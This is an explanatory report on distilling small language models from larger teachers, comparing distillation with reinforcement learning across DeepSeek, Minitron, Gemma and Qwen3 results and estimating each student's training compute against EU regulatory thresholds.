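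### Distillation and reinforcement learning on one base

To test whether a teacher was necessary, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base of its 32-billion-parameter student, without one. As with R1, the model tried problems and was rewarded for correct answers. At each step it wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems in mathematics, programming or science. Training ran for more than 10,000 steps, so the model wrote more than five million answers.

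| Training given to Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model did best on all four tests, with the widest margins on the harder mathematics and programming. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained with reinforcement learning alone need enormous computing power and may still not match distilled ones.

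DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the predecessor of R1, in nearly the same way as the small model for 10,400 steps, but started from the much larger DeepSeek-V3-Base. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so a similar amount of trial and error took the large model far beyond the small one. Once a large model had found good ways of reasoning, fine-tuning on written examples gave the small model most of the benefit. This dependence on a large model limits what distillation can do, and DeepSeek expects that going beyond existing abilities will still take more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

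The comparison favors distillation because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. It also tests only one reinforcement learning recipe, an early one. DeepSeek's first attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model and a small mixture-of-experts model produced no meaningful gain on AIME, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. A later attempt with Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

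Later results have narrowed the gap. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning beat distillation on Qwen2.5-32B. A version trained with DAPO, a newer reinforcement learning method, averaged 93.6% on three mathematics tests easier than AIME, compared with 91.4% for a version distilled from R1. Among smaller models, Yan and colleagues list POLARIS-4B-Preview, which its developers made by applying reinforcement learning to Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. It scored 81.2% on AIME 2024, well above DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences*, 500 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on the same contest from 11.9% to 35.6%.

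Neither of these two small models shows what reinforcement learning can do without a teacher, because Alibaba had already used distillation to train the small Qwen3 models. DeepSeek's is still the only AIME comparison here in which the models start from the same base model.

### What a model can solve in many attempts

The two methods may also teach different things. A higher score can mean that a model solves new problems, or that it solves more reliably the problems it could already solve now and then. A measure called pass@k helps to separate these. The model makes k attempts at a problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one of them is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

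pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. If training raises its pass@1 to 50%, its pass@256 rises only from 92% to almost 100%. At large k, only problems that the model almost never solves stay unsolved.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues used pass@k to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than the trained version at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.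 Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as developers currently practise it, makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

Lucky guesses could inflate these results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems, which the base model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems. The pattern was the same in programming, where it is nearly impossible to guess code that passes every test.

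Yue and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and with a version of that base trained by reinforcement learning. Unlike the reinforcement-learning version, the distilled model had a pass@k well above the base model's throughout the range they tested. It could solve some problems that the base model did not solve even after many attempts.

The training methods suggest why. In the kind of reinforcement learning DeepSeek uses, the model writes a group of answers to a problem, and the procedure compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the method can only strengthen what the model already sometimes produces. In distillation, the student trains on a complete solution, even if it could not have found one. A step it would almost never have written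 adds a lot to the loss, and training makes that step more likely.

Yue and colleagues' conclusion that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns goes further than this evidence, which comes from one distilled model. That model also trained on 800,000 samples full of mathematical facts and techniques, so it might solve a wider range of problems as much because of added knowledge as because of better reasoning. A pass@k curve also shows only that the base model did not solve a problem in the number of attempts allowed, not that it never could. Whether the gain came from knowledge or reasoning matters less for the question of what a student can do, because either kind came from the teacher's traces and left the student's own compute almost unchanged.

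### Training on a thousand examples

Some developers have used far less data. The s1 project fine-tuned models on s1K, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen problems with long reasoning traces. LIMO, short for "less is more for reasoning", used a similarly small set. If a thousand examples were enough to make a strong reasoning model, almost anyone could distill one.

The scores for s1 need careful interpretation because the project combined its data with budget forcing, a test-time technique. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, describe budget forcing as making a model continue a single line of reasoning for longer. They argue that a reasoning score measures the whole system, including the prompt and the token budget, not just the model's weights.

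*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) puts models trained on s1K beside DeepSeek's students:

| Model | MATH | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with s1K | 42.6 | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 81.8 | 40.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with s1K | 79.4 | 41.4 | 23.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 90.4 | 55.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with s1K | 87.0 | 60.1 | 36.7 |
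| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 91.4 | 59.6 | 83.3 |

At 32 billion parameters, the model trained on the thousand examples in s1K matched DeepSeek's student on GPQA and came close on MATH, but trailed it by more than 40 points on AIME. The s1 team's improved model, s1.1-32B, reached only 43.3% on AIME, while DeepSeek reported an average of 72.6% for its 32-billion-parameter student. The smallest model gained far less from s1K than from DeepSeek's data on every test. Nearly all the AIME scores are exact multiples of 1/30, which suggests one attempt per problem. The individual scores are therefore noisy, but not enough to explain the gap at 32 billion parameters.

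The usual explanation for the small-data results is that the base model already learned the mathematics in pretraining, and the traces mainly teach it to work at length and check itself before answering. The table is consistent with this, since a small model trained on the thousand examples scored 6.7% on AIME, while a large model trained on the same examples scored 36.7%.

The *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) compares Nanbeige's own 3-billion-parameter base model with several of Alibaba's Qwen3 base models after fine-tuning them on identical data with the same training settings. The data came from three public datasets, with 500,000 examples sampled from each. The Nanbeige model consistently beat Qwen3-8B-Base, which is more than twice its size. So the result of fine-tuning depends heavily on the abilities the base model already has, and parameter count is a poor guide to those.

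Small base models can already solve many difficult problems before distillation if they are given enough attempts. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) tested two of them on AIME 2025. With 256 attempts at each problem, Qwen2.5-3B solved 43.3% of the problems and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model solved 56.7%, though some of these solutions were probably lucky guesses. The intended teacher, QwQ-32B, solved 76.7% with 64 attempts at each problem. A student could therefore raise its single-attempt score a great deal just by becoming reliable on problems it already solves occasionally, and it would still have more to learn from the teacher.

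A student can improve even when some of the teacher's answers are wrong. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), Qwen2.5-32B was trained on R1's unfiltered answers to all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, one per problem. About 15% of those answers were wrong. The student still did notably better than its base model, and it wrote longer answers to the harder problems. If the traces mainly teach a way of working, an occasional wrong final answer would do little harm.

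Drawing out existing ability is thus a good explanation for large gains from small datasets. It is less complete for DeepSeek's students, which had 800 times as many examples as s1K and, in the one case Yue and colleagues tested, solved problems that the base model could not solve. The explanation also offers regulators little reassurance, because a base model's training compute is the same before and after someone uses a thousand examples to bring out its abilities.

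### Students since 2025

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the 8-billion-parameter student that Wani and colleagues studied, in May 2025. It scored 86% on AIME 2024, more than 13 points above DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student from four months earlier. It also beat Alibaba's own Qwen3-32B, which scored 81.4%. Both the teacher, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and the base model had improved, so we can't tell from the gain which of them mattered more.

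In January 2026, Yan and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud released DASD-4B-Thinking, a student half that size. They started from an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B and used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the teacher. They used 448,000 samples, about half as many as DeepSeek, and trained on most of them for six epochs. In their early trials, returns diminished quickly. A student trained on 50,000 mathematics samples reached 76.1% on AIME 2025, and doubling the number of samples added less than three points.

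Choosing better samples raised the score as much as doubling their number. Yan and colleagues preferred responses containing sentences to which the teacher assigned a high probability and the student a low one. With 50,000 samples picked this way, the score rose to 79.2%. This method requires the teacher's probability for each token it wrote as well as the text, but many closed models provide these probabilities through their APIs. Varied samples also helped. Traces generated at a higher temperature were harder for the student to learn but raised its AIME 2025 score by four points.

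The number of training examples is by itself a weak predictor of how good a student will be. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, another student of R1-0528, trained on 30 million examples and scored 78.2% on AIME 2025. OpenThoughts3-7B trained on 1.2 million and scored 53.3%. DASD-4B-Thinking, with fewer parameters and less data than either, scored 83.3%.

The strongest small models add reinforcement learning after distillation. In *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe VibeThinker-1.5B, from the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo. During distillation they saved the versions of the model that solved the widest range of problems in several attempts, even if another version was more accurate on the first. They averaged the parameters of these versions, then used reinforcement learning to make correct solutions more frequent. This division of work between the two methods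 fits the pass@k evidence.

VibeThinker-1.5B scored 80.3% on AIME 2024, up from 6.7% for its base model and slightly above the original R1's 79.8%. Sina Weibo put the cost of the model's post-training at $7,800, which excludes the cost of the base model. DeepSeek's figure for R1, which also excludes pretraining, was $294,000, including $10,000 to create the fine-tuning data.

*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the company's next model in June. The developers started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Several strong teacher models, which the paper does not name, wrote multiple solutions to each problem. The developers fine-tuned the student first on the whole dataset and then only on hard problems with reasoning traces of at least 5,000 tokens. Next, they used reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and science. They then collected the best traces from those stages and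 fine-tuned a single model on them, a step called self-distillation because the teachers are earlier versions of the student. A last round of reinforcement learning trained the model to follow instructions more reliably.

| Model | Parameters | Source of its reasoning | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 671 billion | Reinforcement learning | 87.5 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | Traces from R1-0528 | 76.3 | 61.1 |
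| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | Reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 80.1 |
| DASD-4B-Thinking | 4 billion | Traces from gpt-oss-120b | 83.3 | 68.4 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | Traces from several teachers, then reinforcement learning and self-distillation | 91.4 | 70.2 |

VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3% on AIME 2026. DeepSeek V3.2, which has more than 200 times as many parameters, scored 94.2%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.7%. VibeThinker-3B also did well on programming problems too recent to have been in most training data. In LeetCode contests held between late April and the end of May 2026, 123 of its 128 submissions passed every test at the first attempt, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 achieved. The three models it was compared with were no longer the best by the end of 2026, but they had been among the strongest available months earlier.

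Training a 3-billion-parameter model on the 18 trillion tokens used for Qwen2.5 takes about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, around 3% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and extra pretraining on code would still leave the total far below it. VibeThinker-3B is thus a much stronger example than DeepSeek's first students of high scores with little compute spent on the student itself. It is unclear how much distillation contributed, since the published scores are for the finished model and include the gains from reinforcement learning. The scores are also uneven. Gemini 3 Pro was more than 20 points ahead on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on knowledge.

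Developers also use distillation to add one skill to a model. In Together AI's *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B*, the student was an Alibaba model that answered in Thai when asked for Lao, and the teacher was a much larger Chinese model. After distillation, the student reached 93% of the teacher's score for translation into Lao and kept its Thai. Together AI sells the training service it used, so it had an interest in a good result.

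## Students trained on a teacher's probabilities: Minitron, Gemma and Qwen3

A written trace contains only the token the teacher picked at each position, but a developer who can run the teacher can also give the student the probabilities of all the other tokens. NVIDIA, Google and Alibaba have all trained small models on such probabilities. The compute used to train these students varies about a thousandfold, from 2 × 10^21 FLOP for a model that NVIDIA pruned from a larger one to more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP for models that Google and Alibaba pretrained in full.

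### One token or a whole distribution

A model turns its logits into probabilities with a function called softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

Suppose a vocabulary has only three words and the text so far is "The cat slept on the". The teacher's logits are 4 for "mat", 3 for "sofa" and 0 for "moon", and the student's are 2, 0 and 1. The last two columns of the table show how hard one training step pushes each of the student's logits up or down. The push is the target probability minus the student's probability, in percentage points.

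| Word | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 1 | Push if the target is the written word "mat" | Push if the target is the teacher's distribution (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 72.1% | 57.4% | 66.5% | +33.5 | +5.6 |
| sofa | 26.5% | 34.8% | 9.0% | −9.0 | +17.5 |
| moon | 1.3% | 7.8% | 24.5% | −24.5 | −23.2 |

The student's main error is giving "moon" a higher probability than "sofa". Training on the written word lowers both, although the student's probability for "sofa" is already too low. Training on the distribution raises "sofa", lowers "moon" and barely changes "mat". If the teacher continued this sentence many times, it would write "sofa" about a quarter of the time, and the pushes from the written words would average out to those in the last column. Both methods therefore train the student toward the same probabilities, but the distribution provides in one step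 what the student would otherwise have to estimate from many samples.

The usual loss is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as before, taken over possible next tokens instead of whole responses:

D(T‖S) = Σ p_T(i) [log p_T(i) − log p_S(i)]

For the three words, the sum is 0.06 + 0.29 − 0.04 = 0.31, and nearly all of it comes from "sofa". The sum is zero when the two distributions are identical.

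Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the name "distillation" and the use of temperature in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. They argued that much of what a model has learned is in the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. An image classifier may give a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the chance it gives to a carrot. When a teacher is nearly certain, these small probabilities have almost no effect on the loss, so Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature of both teacher and student during training to increase that effect.

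The first experiment in "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" used handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller one made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they adjusted a single parameter, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

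In speech recognition, a model trained on the full dataset classified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly. The same model trained on 3% of the data reached 44.5% with ordinary labels and 57.0% with a teacher's probabilities. The student needed so little data because its teacher had already trained on all of it.

In logit distillation, the developer has to run the teacher over the student's training text, so in most large cases the teacher is the developer's own model or an open one.

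### How NVIDIA makes a Minitron model

NVIDIA makes its Minitron models by removing parts of a larger model and then distilling the original into what is left. The first Minitron models came from Nemotron-4 15B, which has 15.6 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*).

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 in this case. Each layer has attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, and neurons, which process each token separately. Between layers, a list of several thousand numbers represents each token, and each position in the list is called an embedding channel. A developer can make a model narrower by removing heads, neurons or channels, or shallower by removing layers.

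To decide what to remove, the NVIDIA researchers ran 1,024 text samples through the model, recorded how strongly each head, neuron and channel responded, and removed those with the weakest responses first. They scored each layer by taking it out and measuring how much worse the model's predictions became, or by comparing the layer's input with its output, since a layer that hardly changes its input contributes little. This scoring requires no training, so it takes very little compute.

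Many combinations of heads, neurons and channels give a model of about 8 billion parameters. The researchers listed 15 of them, trained each on 1.8 billion tokens and continued with the best. Ranking them before this training would have been misleading, because the order changed a lot in the first few hundred steps.

A freshly trimmed model predicts badly, and distillation corrects this. Both models process the same text, and training reduces the divergence between the trimmed model's probabilities and the original's at every token. Muralidharan and colleagues got the best results when this divergence was the only loss, with no reward for predicting the actual next token. They used 94 billion tokens for the training. To make a 4-billion-parameter model, they trimmed the 8-billion one again but kept the 15-billion one as the teacher.

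*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that NVIDIA then applied the method to two other companies' models, Mistral NeMo 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. NVIDIA did not have the models' original training data, and they were poor teachers on unfamiliar text. The researchers therefore first trained each teacher on about 100 billion tokens of the data they planned to use for distillation, a step they call teacher correction.

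The table compares the results. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and MBPP asks for short Python programs. All the scores are for base models, before any training to follow instructions.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 15B (teacher) | 15.6 billion | 8 trillion | 66.6 | 48.5 | 38.0 |
| Minitron 8B | 8.3 billion | 94 billion | 63.8 | 51.3 | 35.2 |
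| Nemotron-3 8B (no teacher) | 8.5 billion | 3.8 trillion | 54.7 | 24.0 | 27.0 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B (teacher) | 12.2 billion | not given | 69.0 | 56.4 | 42.6 |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B | 8.4 billion | 380 billion | 69.5 | 58.5 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 65.3 | 48.6 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B, narrower | 4.5 billion | 94 billion | 60.5 | 41.2 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B, shallower | 4.5 billion | 94 billion | 58.7 | 16.8 | 30.7 |

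Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B slightly outscored its teacher on all three tests with two-thirds of the parameters. The shallower Llama student, which lost half its layers, ran faster than the narrower one but did far worse on the word problems in GSM8K. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) concluded that distillation alone had not restored the teacher's reasoning in this shallower model. Later training made up much of the difference. After NVIDIA trained both students on mathematics, code and instructions, the shallower one scored 71.1% on GSM8K and the narrower one 79.8%, against 83.8% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

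### What pruning saves

Minitron 8B needed 40 times fewer training tokens than Nemotron-3 8B and beat it by nine points on MMLU. Muralidharan and colleagues report this as a 16% gain, relative to Nemotron-3 8B's score. But Nemotron-3 8B was from an older generation, so some of the gain may not come from pruning or distillation.

The Minitron paper also compares ways of making a 4-billion-parameter model with what it describes as equal compute. A model trained from random parameters scored 24.4% on MMLU after 150 billion tokens, no better than guessing among four options. A trimmed and distilled model scored 37.8% after 100 billion. The compute was probably not quite equal, because running the teacher on 100 billion tokens adds 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP to the student's 2.5 × 10^21, so the distillation run used about 1.5 times as much compute as the other. This hardly affects the comparison, because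 the model without a teacher still scored only 26.2% after 400 billion tokens, when it had used more compute than the distilled model and its teacher together.

The saving is much smaller for a whole family of models. Training the 15-, 8- and 4-billion-parameter models separately would take 1.8 times as much compute as training the largest and deriving the other two from it. The largest model still has to be pretrained, which takes more than half the compute needed to train all three separately.

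### Compute that a pruned student inherits

A pruned student is hard to fit into any count of training compute, because its teacher is also its base model. For Minitron 8B, the relevant amounts are:

Distillation run: 6 × (8.3 × 10^9) × (94 × 10^9) ≈ 4.7 × 10^21 FLOP

Teacher reading the same text: 2 × (15.6 × 10^9) × (94 × 10^9) ≈ 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP

Pretraining the teacher: 6 × (15.6 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP

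Minitron 8B is well above the EU's 10^23 FLOP line, because the student started with parameter values from the teacher's pretraining and its student-only compute has to include those 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The tokens in the table above alone would put it about 20 times below the line. The teacher-inclusive total is only slightly higher than the student-only total, since it adds just the compute the teacher used to read the text. With DeepSeek's students, by contrast, counting the teacher as well as the base model roughly doubled the total.

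NVIDIA removed about half of the teacher's parameters. There is no technical basis for counting only a proportional share of the teacher's pretraining compute toward the student, because the removed parameters had influenced how the remaining ones developed during pretraining. Even that share would be 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP, which is still above the threshold.

The order of the steps can also change the training compute total. Sreenivas and colleagues tried correcting the teacher before pruning it, so that the student inherited the corrected parameters, and correcting it alongside the distillation, so that the student inherited the original ones. The two students were about equally good, but a strict count of the compute that directly shaped the student's parameters would include the correction only for the first.

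The European Commission's general approach handles pruning better than written traces, because it counts the compute behind the weights a developer starts from toward the 10^25 threshold. A company that prunes somebody else's model falls under the one-third rule instead. NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter Llama students took about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP each for distillation, plus 4.8 × 10^21 for correcting the teacher and 1.5 × 10^21 for running the teacher during distillation. The total is a 27th of the amount that would make NVIDIA the provider of a new model under that rule, even though each student has half the original's parameters and a different architecture.

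*SlimQwen* has since explored pruning and distillation in the pretraining of large mixture-of-experts models. It is cited in *Let the Data Decide* (2026), which studies distillation during continued pretraining.

### Gemma: a teacher from the first token

Google DeepMind's Gemma models are open models small enough to run on a single computer or, in some cases, a phone. The company used a teacher throughout pretraining for two of the three sizes described in *Gemma 2* (2024). The student starts from random parameters and is trained on web pages, code and scientific articles. At each position, its target is the teacher's probability distribution over the next token instead of the actual next token.

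Google DeepMind used distillation to get more out of the text, not to shorten training. Small models had been improving mainly because developers trained them for longer, with diminishing returns. The company wanted to simulate training on more text than exists, so it used the teacher's probabilities as a richer target and trained on more than 50 times the number of tokens that would, in theory, produce the best model from a fixed amount of compute.

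In one trial, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 60.3% on three tests when trained normally and 67.7% when trained with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. Both runs used the same number of tokens, but running the teacher roughly doubled the compute for the second.

Every model in the next generation, Gemma 3, was trained with a teacher. Gemma 3's vocabulary has about 262,000 entries, so storing all of the teacher's probabilities for 14 trillion tokens would take about 7 million terabytes, at two bytes per probability. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers sampled 256 entries per token, favoring the likely ones, and set the probabilities of the rest to zero.

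The reports give enough detail to calculate the pretraining compute of each language model:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Pretraining FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.61 billion | 2 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.24 billion | 8 trillion | 4.4 × 10^23 | 4% |
| Gemma 2 27B (no teacher in pretraining) | 27.2 billion | 13 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 21% |
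| Gemma 3 1B | 1.00 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.88 billion | 4 trillion | 9.3 × 10^22 | 0.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.8 billion | 12 trillion | 8.5 × 10^23 | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.0 billion | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 | 23% |

Training a distilled student can still take a lot of compute. Training Gemma 3 27B, for example, took about two-thirds as much compute as pretraining DeepSeek-V3, and roughly a thousand times as much as the run that turned Qwen2.5-32B into a reasoning model. Someone who knew only Gemma's training compute would correctly place it among the serious models of its time, though below the systemic-risk threshold.

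The compute used to run the teacher is no longer negligible either. Running a model on a text takes a third as much compute as training it on that text, so running a teacher three times the size of its student takes as much compute as training the student. *Gemma 2* indicates that the 27-billion-parameter model was the teacher for the 9-billion one. If so, running the teacher took 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as training the student.

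Gemma 3 4B's own training compute, an estimated 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is just short of the legal threshold of 10^23. Adding the forward passes of any teacher with more than about 0.9 billion parameters would take the total over. The Commission excludes such compute at this threshold, but the estimate is only 7% below it, a gap well within the permitted error. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* does not name the teacher, so outsiders can't calculate a total that includes the teacher's compute for any of the four models.

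Google DeepMind describes the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B as competitive with Gemma 2 27B, which took 23 times as much pretraining compute. That holds in mathematics, where the 4B model scored 75.6% on MATH and the 27B model scored 55.6%. But the 4B model scored lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (43.6% against 56.9%), and on programming (12.6% against 20.4%). Gemma 3's post-training probably explains much of this pattern, because it combined distillation from a large instruction-tuned teacher with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions to mathematical problems.

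Gemma 3 27B had a preliminary Chatbot Arena rating of 1338 in March 2025, above DeepSeek-V3's 1318 and the 1269 of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 15 times as many parameters as Gemma. In Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, so the ratings reflect what people like in an answer as well as what a model can do.

Earlier studies had often found that small students learn better from smaller teachers. Google DeepMind saw the same in short training runs, but in longer runs the larger teacher was better. Developers who can train a student for a long time therefore have a reason to use their largest teacher.

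The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining and post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, which suggests distillation in both stages, but it never mentions distillation and gives no token counts. The largest model, with 31 billion parameters, would need about 54 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, almost four times as many as Gemma 3 27B used. The mixture-of-experts model, with 3.8 billion active parameters, would need about 440 trillion, so its training compute is almost certainly far below 10^25 FLOP. It scored 88.3% on AIME 2026 and 82.3% on GPQA Diamond, against 20.8% and 42.4% for Gemma 3 27B. Some of the improvement comes from Gemma 4's ability to write out its reasoning before it answers, which Gemma 3 lacked.

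### On-policy distillation and the reverse divergence

In pretraining, the student learns from text that people wrote. For post-training, *Gemma 2* also mentions on-policy distillation, which uses text that the student writes itself. This addresses the weakness of training on a teacher's traces, where the student never practises recovering from its own mistakes.

The usual loss turns the Kullback–Leibler divergence around:

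D(S‖T) = Σ p_S(i) [log p_S(i) − log p_T(i)]

The average is now weighted by the student's probabilities, so the loss depends mostly on what the student tends to write. In the three-word example, "mat" adds −0.05, "sofa" −0.10 and "moon" 0.71, for a total of 0.56. This reverse loss comes from "moon", a poor choice that the student favors, whereas almost all of the forward loss came from "sofa", a good choice that it neglected. So a small student that can't reproduce everything its teacher might write can still get a low loss by keeping to things the teacher would find likely.

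In practice, training can use an estimate instead of the full sum over the vocabulary. When the student writes a token, its log-probability for that token minus the teacher's is an unbiased estimate of the sum. *Beyond the Best Teacher* (2026) uses this form of the loss, which needs only those two log-probabilities. The difference is about 2.9 if the student writes "moon", so training makes that word less likely, and −1.1 if it writes "sofa", which training makes more likely.

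In *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Lu (2025) compares three ways of training a model to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach, where the player finds out who won but not which moves decided the game. Training on a teacher's traces is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the player's own moves. Lu tried all three on reasoning problems and concluded that such frequent feedback makes training much more compute-efficient.

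Which direction of the divergence works better depends on the task. Muralidharan and colleagues found the forward version better for repairing pruned base models, and they cite other work that favored the reverse version for teaching models to follow instructions. In *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student trains first with the forward divergence on 20,000 solutions from a larger Qwen3 model, then with the reverse divergence on its own answers to 50,000 other prompts.

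### Qwen3: distillation against reinforcement learning

Alibaba used a similar sequence for its Qwen3 models, released in 2025. It put the two largest, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, through four stages of post-training, two of which used reinforcement learning. In place of those stages, it trained the six smaller models first on the large models' written outputs and then on the smaller models' own answers, with target logits from one of the large models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), this took a tenth of the GPU-hours that the four stages would have taken.

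The company also compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both runs started from the same version of Qwen3-8B and used only mathematics and programming problems. This version had already been trained on a teacher's outputs, unlike the base model in DeepSeek's comparison. Figures in parentheses are pass@64.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
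|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better on every test with a tenth of the GPU-hours. But those hours do not include training the teacher, which had learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning. Alibaba did that training once and could then reuse the teacher for six students.

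Alibaba reads the pass@64 figures as evidence that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve while reinforcement learning did not. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings but adds little support for them, since the rise in pass@64 amounts to one more problem in each contest.

The chip time is tiny compared with the model's pretraining. At the rate DeepSeek achieved when it pretrained V3, 1,800 GPU-hours come to about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.1% of the 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP that went into Qwen3-8B. This conversion is rough, since Alibaba's chips and workload may have been quite different. Still, the student gained 19 points on AIME 2024 with almost no increase in its total compute.

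Across the Qwen3 family, scores follow a student's compute only loosely. The FLOP figures assume that each model trained on the full 36 trillion tokens.

| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining FLOP | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (teacher) | 22 billion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 85.7 | 81.5 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-32B (teacher) | 32 billion | 6.9 × 10^24 | 81.4 | 72.9 | 68.4 | 65.7 |
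| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 billion | 6.5 × 10^23 | 80.4 | 70.9 | 65.8 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 79.3 | 70.4 | 64.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 76.0 | 67.3 | 62.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 73.8 | 65.6 | 55.9 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 3.7 × 10^23 | 48.3 | 36.8 | 40.1 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 10.7 | 15.1 | 27.9 | 12.3 |

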